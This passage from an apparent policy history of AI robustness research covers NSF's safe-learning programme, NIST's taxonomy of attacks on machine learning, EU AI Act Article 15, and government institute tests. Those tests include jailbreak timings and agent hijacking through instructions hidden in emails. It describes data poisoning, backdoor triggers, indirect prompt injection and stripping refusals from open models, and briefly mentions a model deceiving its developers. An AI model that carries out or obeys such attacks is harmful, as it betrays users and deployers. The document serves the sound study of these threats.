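An appendix to the 2021 paper also suggests that work on rare events and work on attacks have less in common than their grouping implies. It lists five kinds of hazard and marks which ones each research problem addresses. Work on rare events addresses four and work on attacks two, but the only kind they share is "known unknowns", dangers that people have identified but don't fully understand.

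### Two objections and the replies

Hendrycks and Woodside argued that high accuracy on familiar inputs does not make a model robust. This was their answer to funders concerned with safety who might object that robustness research mainly improves ordinary performance, which companies will pay for anyway. Tesla had collected petabytes of driving data without solving the robustness problem. Even on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, no model was as robust as a person.

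They also did not think that robustness research did much for ordinary performance. For images, nearly all the methods failed to improve ordinary accuracy, and adversarial training made it much worse. The one exception they noted was that difficult examples written by people did seem to make language models more capable in general. Their answer is convincing for images, but they acknowledged that it leads to another problem, because developers may not want a defence that makes their product worse.

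The other objection was that the field already had plenty of researchers, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely agreed. They rated twelve problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Only adversarial robustness received the lowest rating for neglectedness, meaning it was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. But they argued that a popular subject can still have neglected parts, such as unforeseen attacks. Hendrycks and Woodside later gave another example, attacks on large models, which university groups seldom had the computing power to study.

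Hendrycks and Woodside also gave a reason for continuing to work on images. At the time, attackers could calculate how to alter images far more effectively than how to alter text. Research on images would therefore test defences against the strongest available opponent, which would be useful practice if future AI systems are strong opponents too. Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions had not included this argument. The argument depends on lessons from images carrying over to other systems, and Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that little knowledge seemed to be passing between image and text research.

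The field's popularity was also a reason to include it. In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks wrote that he wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety. He thought this would never happen if people who worried about advanced AI ignored or sneered at those who studied present-day problems "such as adversaries". The paper mostly left the risk of human extinction implicit to avoid putting such readers off.

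### The joint programme and its money

NSF published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the solicitation for the joint programme, in February 2023. A learning-enabled system is one with machine learning components, such as a self-driving car. Its first sentence is about AI systems that "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings". The abstract of the 2021 paper has almost the same words in the same order, so whoever drafted the solicitation had probably read the paper. Hendrycks held fellowships from both NSF and Open Philanthropy while he worked on it.

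NSF expected to award $20 million, half in 2023 and half in 2024. Each year it would fund up to five projects of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million, for a maximum of $10 million.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, nearly as much as the $6.2 million total for its sixteen robustness grants. If this money was part of the $20 million, NSF's own share was $15 million. NSF named Good Ventures as the third partner but did not state how much it contributed. Good Ventures pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so the $5 million may well be their joint contribution.

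NSF, not its philanthropic partners, ran the review and made the awards. The partners could observe, read unsigned reviews and receive progress reports, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. Only American universities and non-profit research organisations could apply, whereas GARD had also been open to companies and foreign groups.

### What NSF meant by safety

NSF wanted developers to ensure that "undesirable system behaviors do not arise" once a system is in use. These included obvious failures, such as crashes and wrong predictions, and silent ones, such as unjustified confidence about unfamiliar inputs or skilful pursuit of an unintended objective. The last is close to what Open Philanthropy had called competent misgeneralisation in its 2021 request for proposals.

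Applicants could choose their own notion of safety. NSF's examples were robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare disasters, safe behaviour in new domains and reliability when people make mistakes. Each proposal then had to do the following:

1. State in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, and why it mattered.
2. Identify the assumptions about the environment on which safety depended.
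3. Provide a technique for establishing how far the system met the requirement.
4. Validate that technique through rigorous simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems.

For the larger projects, NSF would return any proposal without an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. It accepted that verifying a system's safety for every possible input might be impossible. Researchers could instead test the system on systematically generated data from realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" conditions.

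GARD had two main metrics, but NSF set no common score. Each team could therefore pick a requirement suited to its own system, such as keeping a drone away from the ceiling, but results were hard to compare across projects. The programme would succeed if developers could explain informally why a system was safe to use in unpredictable surroundings and then support that explanation with rigorous evidence.

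NSF made resilience to unexpected conditions, or "unknown unknowns", central to the programme. It thought this would require better ways to monitor systems in use and sometimes to inspect a model's internal workings. Michael Littman of NSF told Federal News Network that the aim was software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. NSF hoped to borrow safety principles from the design of bridges and aeroplanes.

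The solicitation stated that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". NSF gave no reason, though it already had a cybersecurity programme that could fund such work. The solicitation also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by raising accuracy on standard tasks, a distinction Hendrycks and Woodside had already drawn. GARD had included attacks and excluded noise, so two US agencies had used "robustness" for nearly opposite halves of the subject.

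### Counting the funded projects

NSF announced 11 projects from the 2023 round, worth $10.9 million in all, with a short summary of each. The table below applies these rules to the titles and summaries:

- **Attackers:** the project deals with someone who deliberately tries to make a system fail.
- **Distribution shift:** it deals with conditions that are new, changing, rare or uncertain.
- **Verification:** it promises a proof, a guarantee or a formal assessment that a system meets a safety requirement.
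- **Monitoring:** it watches a system in use, or detects unfamiliar data there.

A project can count under more than one heading.

| Institutions | Subject | Attackers | Distribution shift | Verification | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin-Madison | Detecting unfamiliar data | | Yes | | Yes |
| Princeton | Supervising robots and intervening | | | | Yes |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems in rare events | | Yes | | |
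| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safe reinforcement learning | | | Yes | |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with precise guarantees | | | Yes | |
| Harvard | Theory of generative AI safety | | | Yes | |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Guarantees for systems that adapt | | Yes | Yes | |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Linking design to online monitoring | | Yes | | Yes |
| Virginia | Stress-testing self-driving software | | Yes | | |
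| Nebraska-Lincoln, Augusta | Assessing autonomous systems | | Yes | Yes | |
| UCLA, Illinois | Safety constraints on generated sequences | | | Yes | |
| **Total** | | **0** | **6** | **6** | **3** |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Counting stress tests and other validation as verification would raise that total to nine by adding Princeton, Virginia Tech and Virginia. Harvard promised "checks and fail-safes", which might count as monitoring.

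The count of zero is more certain. The Virginia project has "adversarial" in its title, but the word refers to difficult traffic scenarios. The researchers planned to use rare but realistic situations to find failures in driving software, then fix them. NSF was evidently willing to fund a search for the worst case as long as the purpose was to prevent accidents.

NSF had told applicants to leave attackers out, so the summaries unsurprisingly don't mention them. The methods may still be useful against an attack. If a team proves that a controller behaves safely for every input within some range, the proof holds whether an input in that range occurs by chance or an attacker chooses it.

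Two longer abstracts fit the same pattern. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* is about "accidental failures" such as a car hitting a pedestrian. The researchers planned to develop a formal language for stating how a system must behave over time, build tools to check whether neural networks meet these requirements, and test the tools on small self-driving cars.

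The other abstract is for a 2024 award to Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, now at Georgia Tech. His listed expertise includes the security of computer-controlled physical systems, but the abstract in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* is about extreme events and monitoring. It repeats much of the solicitation's wording. The solicitation clearly affected how he described the project, but one abstract is not enough to tell whether he would otherwise have studied attacks.

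The programme returned to the subject of attackers in February 2025, when Rajeev Alur held a workshop for its researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Most of them worked in control theory, formal methods or computer-controlled physical systems, so the organisers also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models. One of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), lists resistance to adversaries as one of three broad types of safety. It also criticises work on image attacks for its narrow threat models, because real disturbances come from rain, fog and people altering the scene. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, the participants treated natural and deliberate disturbances as parts of one problem.

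### NSF's other route for research on attackers

Researchers could apply for NSF money to study attackers through its cybersecurity programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC). Grants Office's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace* reproduces an earlier call that lists machine learning and AI alongside topics such as cryptography, hardware security and intrusion detection. NSF's cybersecurity funding also paid for a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, according to AIwire's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace*.

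According to the synopsis in HigherGov's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace*, the current version of the programme aims to give people good reason to trust computer networks, "particularly in the face of malicious intent". Its applicants look for weaknesses that someone could exploit, whereas applicants to the joint programme had to consider failures that could happen without an attacker.

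Research on the same kind of system could fall on either side of this line. Fanxin Kong holds an NSF award for early-career researchers, outside the joint programme, to study attacks on systems trained by safe reinforcement learning. *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, the award abstract on CPS-VO, notes that such systems obey safety constraints but remain open to attack during training and use. The Michigan and Pennsylvania teams in the table also worked on safe reinforcement learning, but the joint programme's rules gave them no reason to consider those attacks.

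Researchers in adversarial machine learning could therefore still get public money despite NSF's exclusion, but they had to apply to a different competition, present their work as security research, and compete with proposals on subjects such as cryptography. A team that wanted to study accidents and attacks as a single problem would have had to play down its work on attacks when applying to the joint programme.

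The joint programme took its last proposals in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the solicitation. Some of the research continued after the programme ended. Augusta University's part of the Nebraska project was due to end on 30 November 2026, and Vamvoudakis's award runs until September 2027.

The cybersecurity programme is still open. NSF relaunched it as SaTC 2.0, adding privacy to the name and dropping its Engineering Directorate from the sponsors, according to Wayne State University's *NSF Releases Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace 2.0 Solicitation*. The federal grants listing *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (NSF SaTC)*, updated in October 2026, gives expected funding of $60 million, awards of $50,000 to $1.2 million and a closing date of 25 January 2027. The expected funding is three times the joint programme's planned total, but it covers all of cybersecurity,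 and the listing reserves none of it for attacks on machine learning.

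## 2023 to 2026: NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker wants

NSF separated research on attacks from research on accidents by sending applicants to different competitions. NIST, the US standards institute, made much the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which covers only failures that somebody causes on purpose. The taxonomy is not tied to grant money and has no legal force. NIST publishes it so that security engineers, machine learning researchers and people who write standards can use the same terms for the same attacks.

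NIST (2019) released an early draft in October 2019 and withdrew it in March 2023, when *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) replaced it as the new draft. Alina Oprea is at Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev is in NIST's computer security division. Commenters included staff of the National Security Agency, the FBI, Germany's information security office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees IARPA. The finished edition came out in January 2024, though its official number includes the year 2023, and a revised edition followed in March 2025.

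### Five questions about an attack

In the current edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify an attack by asking five questions:

1. Is the system predictive or generative? A predictive system assigns labels or estimates numbers, as an image classifier does. A generative system produces text, pictures or other content.
2. Does the attack take place during training or after deployment?
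3. What does the attacker want?
4. What can the attacker control?
5. How much does the attacker know about the system?

Three of the goals come from ordinary computer security. In an availability breakdown, the attacker wants to stop other people from using the system, for example by making it very slow. In an integrity violation, the attacker wants the system to do its job wrongly in a way that suits the attacker. In a privacy compromise, the attacker wants information that should stay private, such as the system's training data or parameters. GARD had excluded privacy attacks. The fourth goal, misuse enablement, applies only to generative systems. The attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

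An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters or the inputs it receives in use, or may only be able to send queries. Attackers of generative systems may also control "resources", which are documents or web pages that the model reads while it works. An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box, with intermediate cases such as knowing a model's design but not its parameters. A white-box attacker also knows about any defence, so this category includes adaptive attacks like those Tramèr and colleagues used against thirteen defences.

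The table applies the five questions to four familiar attacks.

| Attack | System | Stage | Goal | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | Predictive | Deployment | Integrity | The input | Everything, in the best-known experiment |
| Poisoned dataset | Either | Training | Depends on the poison | Some of the training data | Varies |
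| Jailbreak | Generative | Deployment | Misuse | Only the queries | Often very little |
| Instructions hidden in an email | Generative | Deployment | Availability, integrity or privacy | Something the model reads | Often very little |

NIST classifies the sticker on the sign as an evasion attack and an integrity violation, because it makes a car's classifier give a wrong answer. If the attackers had designed the sticker on their own model and hoped it would also fool the car, it would be a black-box attack, but the rest of its classification would stay the same. Knocking the sign down is outside the taxonomy, because NIST covers only attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning.

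NIST classifies the poisoning of a dataset by the attacker's goal. Poisoning meant to make the model useless to everybody is an attack on availability, while poisoning meant to make it misread one particular photograph, or to plant a backdoor in an image classifier, is an attack on integrity. A backdoor attack also requires control of a later input, which has to carry the trigger. In a chatbot, the trigger might be a word that switches off all the safeguards, in which case the goal is misuse. Poisoning can be quite cheap. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change their content. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), the previous edition, cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.001% of such a dataset caused targeted failures.

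NIST calls the hidden email an *indirect* prompt injection to distinguish it from a *direct* one, in which a user overrides the developer's instructions.

The taxonomy also covers both effects of adding sentences about cats to maths problems, as Rajeev and colleagues did. The wrong answers violate integrity, and the unusually long ones burden availability.

In 2025, NIST gave most types of attack a code so that other documents could cite them. Evasion is NISTAML.022 and indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015. Jailbreaks share NISTAML.018 with other attacks by a system's user. That code appears in the index under all four goals, so a contract that cited it would also have to name the goal. The index has a fifth heading, supply chain attacks, which describes how an attacker gets in rather than what the attacker wants. In its online record of the 2025 edition, NIST has acknowledged an error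 on the first page of the index.

### What chatbots changed

The three versions differ mainly in how they deal with generative AI.

| | March 2023 draft | January 2024 edition | March 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Two, from NIST and Northeastern University | Four, with two from the security company Robust Intelligence | Six, with one each from the US and UK government institutes |
| Questions about an attack | Four | Five, with type of system added | Five |
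| Attacker's goals | Availability, integrity, privacy | The same three, plus abuse | The same three, plus misuse enablement |
| Prompt injection | A remark in the closing discussion | Part of the taxonomy | Part of the taxonomy |
| Agents | Not a separate topic | A short entry | A separate section |

Oprea and Vassilev wrote their draft a few months after ChatGPT was released. They mentioned prompt injection only near the end, as a way of triggering bad behaviour in chatbots. An attacker might change the subject of a conversation without the user noticing, and the chatbot might then give harmful advice. They thought this went "beyond the traditional harms" in their classification, but they did not change it.

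Ten months later, the finished edition had a separate branch for generative systems and a fourth goal, abuse. Vassilev and colleagues defined abuse as repurposing a system to achieve the attacker's own objectives, such as producing hate speech or malicious code. This definition covers a user who gets a chatbot to write propaganda. It also covers a stranger who plants instructions on a web page that cause a chatbot reading the page to send its user to a fraudulent site. These cases call for different defences because the user is the attacker in the first and the victim in the second.

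In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues replaced the abuse category with misuse enablement, which means deliberately getting around technical restrictions on what a system may do. They reclassified most attacks on honest users as integrity violations. The reclassified attacks include fraudulent recommendations and emails that make an assistant forward the same malicious email to others.

Misuse enablement is a practical category because NIST can use it without deciding which outputs are harmful. Much the same techniques defeat a safeguard whatever subject it forbids. Rando and colleagues had complained that nobody has a formula for "harmful", and this definition leaves the system's owner to decide what to forbid. But whether an attack has occurred then depends on the owner's rules. If a company releases a model with no safeguards and a user asks it how to make a bomb, this is not an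 attack under the 2025 definition because the user has circumvented nothing, although the danger to the public may be greater. The 2024 definition could have counted it as abuse.

The new authors in 2025 included Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. Both institutes were testing models for dangerous uses, so the change suited their work. It is unclear whether Hamin and Davies caused it, since the six authors state only that they contributed equally.

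NIST also changed where it draws the line between adversarial machine learning and ordinary cybersecurity. The 2024 edition had a section on model files that run malicious code when opened. The 2025 edition drops that section and keeps only supply chain attacks that exploit how models learn from data. It also adds an attack in which someone with access to a model's parameters retrains the model so that it no longer refuses requests.

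In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues defined an adversarial example as an input that an attacker can get misclassified "with only minimal perturbation". In 2025 they added "often" before that phrase. The change addresses a complaint by Gilmer and colleagues, who had argued in 2018 that few real attackers need their changes to be small. A new section on real attacks in the 2025 report supports that argument. During the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, with methods that included wearing masks and holding up pictures of other people. In another case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them with simple methods such as cropping and blurring, without calculating anything.

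### What defences cannot promise

Vassilev and colleagues describe defences along with attacks, and acknowledge that most defences are poor. They consider three kinds of defence against evasion to have held up. The best known is adversarial training, though it requires more computing and reduces accuracy.

In randomized smoothing, a program makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each one, and gives the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, it is mathematically guaranteed not to change when the input is altered slightly. The method works even on large collections of photographs, though only some images qualify for the guarantee, and accuracy again falls. It is also good evidence for Ford and colleagues' view that behaviour in noise and behaviour under attack are closely connected, since it uses the program's behaviour in noise to guarantee its behaviour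 under attack.

The remaining kind is formal verification, in which researchers prove that a network's output stays correct for every input within some range. The computation required rises steeply as models grow, and nobody yet knows how to make it practical for the largest ones.

Florian Tramèr proved that a method for detecting adversarial examples could, at least in principle, be turned into one for classifying them correctly, so solving detection would go a long way towards solving classification. The proof adds to DARPA's reasons for refusing to fund detection alone.

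The outlook is worse for language models. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that there was no "comprehensive or foolproof solution" to adversarial prompting. The 2025 edition cites a theoretical result that helps explain why. If training makes an unwanted behaviour less likely but still possible, some prompt will bring it out. The result does not establish how long that prompt must be or how hard it is to find, which matters a great deal in practice.

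NIST therefore advises developers to assume that a model will sometimes obey an attacker, and to limit the damage. One design uses two language models with different permissions, so that the model that reads strangers' emails cannot send any. Testing still helps, because each weakness a developer finds and fixes makes an attack more work, and some attackers will give up.

Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography, which they say often has mathematical proofs of security that machine learning lacks. This somewhat overstates cryptography's advantage, since most everyday encryption depends on unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard. Still, cryptographers can usually state exactly what they are assuming, whereas the designer of a typical language model defence can say only that it has stopped the attacks tried so far.

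They also complain that results from different papers are seldom comparable because researchers make different assumptions about the attacker. They want anyone who proposes a defence to try seriously to break it, and admit that many evaluations are weak partly because this takes effort.

### The price in accuracy

In the 2023 draft, Oprea and Vassilev stated that it is impossible to maximize accuracy, robustness and fairness at the same time. The 2025 edition says only that this "may not be possible" and suggests a way to compare the options.

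Suppose that a developer has four versions of an image classifier:

| Version | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A, with no defence | 90% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 75% | 45% |
| D | 60% | 65% |

The developer can discard C, because B is better in both columns. Choosing between A, B and D involves a trade-off, because switching from one to another improves one column and worsens the other. Economists call these three choices Pareto optimal. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting defences this way and leaving the choice to the organisation that will use the system. It might choose A for a photo album and B for a building's entry system.

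The comparison includes the harm to ordinary accuracy, which GARD's main metric left out. On GARD's metric, D would beat B by 0.69 to 0.5. But a plot doesn't produce a winner, and a funder who wants a numerical target still has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Adding fairness or ease of explanation, which can also conflict with robustness, makes the choice even harder.

### Robustness without attackers

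NIST gives another definition of robustness in its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The chapter reproduced as *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system and places robustness under "valid and reliable", next to accuracy. It uses an international standard's definition of robustness, a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and gives "generalizability" as another word for it. Adversarial examples and data poisoning appear under a different characteristic, "secure and resilient", as common concerns.

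The two headings overlap. A sticker on a sign is presumably one of the "variety of circumstances" in which a car should keep working. A resilient system must withstand "unexpected changes" in its environment, which would include fog. NIST acknowledges this by saying that resilience "relates to robustness".

The difference still matters to anyone who tests a system. An engineer who used the framework's definition of robustness could reasonably measure accuracy in rain and fog and never try an attack. The taxonomy would lead the same engineer to run attacks instead, because Vassilev and colleagues use the word for the ability to withstand them. They say they take the concept from the framework, but they use it more narrowly. NIST is revising the framework and could resolve the difference there.

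The European Union's AI Act makes the division part of the law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4, on robustness, covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers attacks, including data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls "adversarial examples". Most of what researchers call adversarial robustness therefore falls under cybersecurity in the Act.

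European officials had not always classified resistance to attack as cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced the change through earlier documents. The 2019 ethics guidelines put it under "technical robustness and safety", and a 2020 white paper did much the same. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act in 2021. One of the Act's introductory recitals still uses the old meaning of robustness, apparently because nobody updated it.

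Nolte and colleagues also found a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which covers accidental threats to computer systems as well as deliberate ones. A high-risk AI system certified under that law can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the certificate covers it. The word "cybersecurity" therefore refers to different sets of failures in the two laws.

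The table shows where five failures would probably go in each scheme. The framework's headings overlap, so its entries are the nearest match.

| Failure | NIST taxonomy | NIST framework | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers make a car misread a sign | Integrity violation | Secure and resilient | Cybersecurity |
| Someone poisons a dataset | Depends on the goal | Secure and resilient | Cybersecurity |
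| A user jailbreaks a chatbot | Misuse enablement | Secure and resilient | Probably cybersecurity |
| A hospital buys a new X-ray machine, and its classifier gets worse | No category | Valid and reliable | Robustness |
| A system's own outputs distort the data it goes on learning from | No category | Valid and reliable | Robustness |

The jailbreak's classification under Article 15 is the least certain. Nolte and colleagues think it fits cybersecurity better than robustness. But paragraph 5 refers to "unauthorised third parties", and a paying customer who gets a chatbot to break its rules may be neither unauthorised nor a third party. Prompt injection by a stranger easily fits the wording.

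Another consequence appears in paragraph 2, which requires the Commission to encourage better ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. The paragraph does not mention cybersecurity, though "any other relevant performance metrics" might include it. Read literally, the Act gives more support to developing tests of how systems handle natural conditions such as fog than tests of how they handle attacks such as adversarial stickers.

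### How a taxonomy can direct research without paying for it

A definition can affect what people study most directly through technical standards, as with Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The Act contains no technical detail, so the Commission asked two European standards bodies to supply it by 30 April 2025, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. Once the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Companies then have a strong reason to pay for whatever tests the standard describes, and researchers have a reason to develop those tests. If adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, the work is likely to go to security specialists.

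NIST wants its taxonomy to inform "other standards and future practice guides". The taxonomy has played at least a small part in the European discussion. Nolte and colleagues, who wrote their paper partly for the people drafting the European standards, cite the 2024 edition when discussing which of the two categories jailbreaks belong in. This is the sort of use NIST had in mind, though a citation in a paper is far from inclusion in a standard.

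A government department buying an AI system could use the taxonomy more directly, by requiring the supplier to test for evasion and indirect prompt injection and citing the codes. A funder could do the same in a solicitation, stating in one line that it would pay for work on misuse enablement but not on privacy. DARPA needed several pages to define GARD's scope in 2019, partly because no such shared list existed. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use, so the department or funder would still have to set its own pass mark.

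Funders have influenced the taxonomy in turn. The 2025 edition mentions TrojAI, the backdoor programme whose tests NIST ran, although it credits the programme to DARPA instead of IARPA. It also cites a UK government call for grants on making society more resilient to AI. The taxonomy is a survey of published research, and it counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Because an attack gets an entry after researchers have studied it, the taxonomy is better suited to organising existing lines of work than to starting new ones, although it points out gaps, such as the shortage of tests for models that handle text and images together.

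### Failures that the taxonomy cannot classify

Three of NIST's five questions are about the attacker, so they can't be answered when there isn't one. The taxonomy therefore leaves out failures caused by the new X-ray machine, by fog, or by a recommendation system that gradually changes its users' tastes and then learns from the result. It also leaves out rare disasters of the kind that NSF's joint programme studied, and a model's skilful pursuit of an unintended objective, which was one of Open Philanthropy's main worries in 2021. A model that deceives its developers while pursuing such an objective is an adversary of a sort, but NIST's categories describe only attacks by people on a system.

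The 2024 edition deliberately excludes design flaws and biases, even those an adversary might exploit. That wording caused a problem with "natural trojans", such as the cow classifier that relies on grass, because attackers can exploit flaws that arose by accident. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues excluded only flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use". The cow classifier's ordinary mistakes are still out of scope, but exploiting them now counts as an evasion attack.

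There is a good case for limiting the taxonomy to attacks, because attacks and accidents often need different responses. If a hospital's classifier fails on images from a new machine, the hospital can retrain it on those images, but an attacker may respond to retraining by looking for another weakness. Engineers can estimate the risk from fog by counting foggy days, whereas the risk from an attack depends on how much effort it takes and what the attacker would gain. Making an attack more laborious may therefore prevent it. A scheme that covered both attacks and accidents would have to drop the questions about goals, access and knowledge that make the taxonomy useful to a security team. NIST covers other risks in its Risk Management Framework.

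Vassilev and colleagues write that resistance to attack may matter for AI safety, but that their field is "neither a complete solution to, nor a subset of" safety or any other single quality of a trustworthy system. They think how these subjects fit together still has to be worked out.

The limit causes the most trouble after a failure, because an operator usually sees the failure before knowing its cause, and a wrong answer looks the same whether or not someone intended it. TrojAI's evaluators had this difficulty even with backdoors they had planted themselves. When a car drives past a stop sign, investigators first have to establish whether anyone tampered with the sign, the training data or the software. Until they know, they can't use NIST's taxonomy to classify the failure, and a European manufacturer may not know which paragraph of Article 15 applies.

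## 2023 to 2026: Government safety institutes test safeguards and agents

NIST's taxonomy can be used to label an attack as a jailbreak or a prompt injection, but not to measure how easily the attack succeeds against a particular product. Two government bodies have tried to measure that. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the United States soon set up a counterpart inside NIST. In 2025, the British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

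The two institutes mostly test finished systems from leading companies, and they treat robustness as two practical questions: how much effort a user needs to defeat the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, a biological weapon, and how easily an outsider can hijack an agent through an email or web page it reads. DARPA's measure, accuracy under attack, can miss a hijacking, as it can a jailbreak, because the agent may carry out the attacker's orders competently.

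### How long a safeguard holds

The UK's AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first overview of two years of testing, on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). The report draws on research on more than 30 advanced systems. It defines safeguards against misuse as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Developers may train the model to refuse, monitor conversations as they happen, or ban malicious users.

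The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, defines safeguards more broadly, as protections that "make sure AI behaves as intended". By that definition, a safeguard would also have to prevent harmful behaviour that no user had asked for. But the institute's safeguard tests measure only how well a system resists a person who is trying to misuse it.

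In these tests, an expert poses as a malicious user and looks for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. The institute records how long this takes. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

The best-known result compares two leading systems, which the institute does not name, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to requests about biological misuse from the earlier system and more than 7 hours from the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute credits improvements of this kind to extra layers of defence at several companies, including better training, live monitoring and faster repair of newly found weaknesses.

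Time is a sensible measure because policymakers can understand it without knowing machine learning. The institute also counts answers that violate the developer's own policy, so it does not have to define "harmful" itself. But a permissive policy gives testers fewer rules to break, which could make a system look better than it is.

The 7 hours is also only an upper limit on the effort needed. An expert could find an attack in that time, and another expert might have been quicker. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

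The two times also measure slightly different things. For the earlier system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, but for the later one, the expert had to develop a new attack. If someone published that attack, others might need only minutes to repeat it until the developer fixed the weakness. The 40-fold difference therefore partly reflects how much attackers already knew about each system.

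The comparison also measured only whether the model complied. The institute points out that compliance may not indicate real danger, because the answers could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

### Uneven progress

Biological misuse is among the risks that developers guard against most heavily, so the comparison shows a favorable case, and the institute found much less progress elsewhere. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The same model was often much easier to jailbreak for requests unrelated to biology. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

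One likely reason is that some subjects have fewer legitimate uses. A developer can refuse most detailed questions about dangerous pathogens without annoying many customers. Questions about software flaws are harder to refuse because people who fix the flaws ask much the same things as people who exploit them.

Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to protect. Users who run a model on their own computers can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor. The developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies already downloaded.

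More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. In a linear fit, GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it.

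In Daniel Ziegler's view, Redwood Research's injury classifier failed mainly because it was not capable enough. That may be true of a small classifier, but the UK data give little reason to expect that greater capability alone will prevent jailbreaks.

The institute argues that safeguards can delay misuse, though it does not expect them to prevent all of it. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a few expensive systems and becomes cheap and widely available later. If the first systems are well protected, governments and companies have time to prepare before attackers can easily use the ability. The institute calls this period an adaptation buffer.

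Safeguards on closed models may delay AI-assisted cyberattacks only briefly. By October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported on its home page that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Since users can remove an open model's safeguards, the gap is a rough limit on how long safeguards on closed models can keep new cyber capabilities from attackers.

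### Agents that obey a stranger

In January 2025, shortly before the renamings, the US institute published a test of agent hijacking, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which now appears under the institute's new name, CAISI. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had done best against known hijacking attacks.

The researchers used AgentDojo, a testing framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings where people might use an agent: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, such as dealing with emails, but the material the agent reads contains instructions for a malicious task. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

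The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the US and UK institutes then worked together to design new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about where a company has deployed its agent.

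A buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have badly misjudged the agent. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem with defences for image classifiers. GARD's rule that teams use only published attacks would have ruled out this kind of exercise, where new attacks produced the main result.

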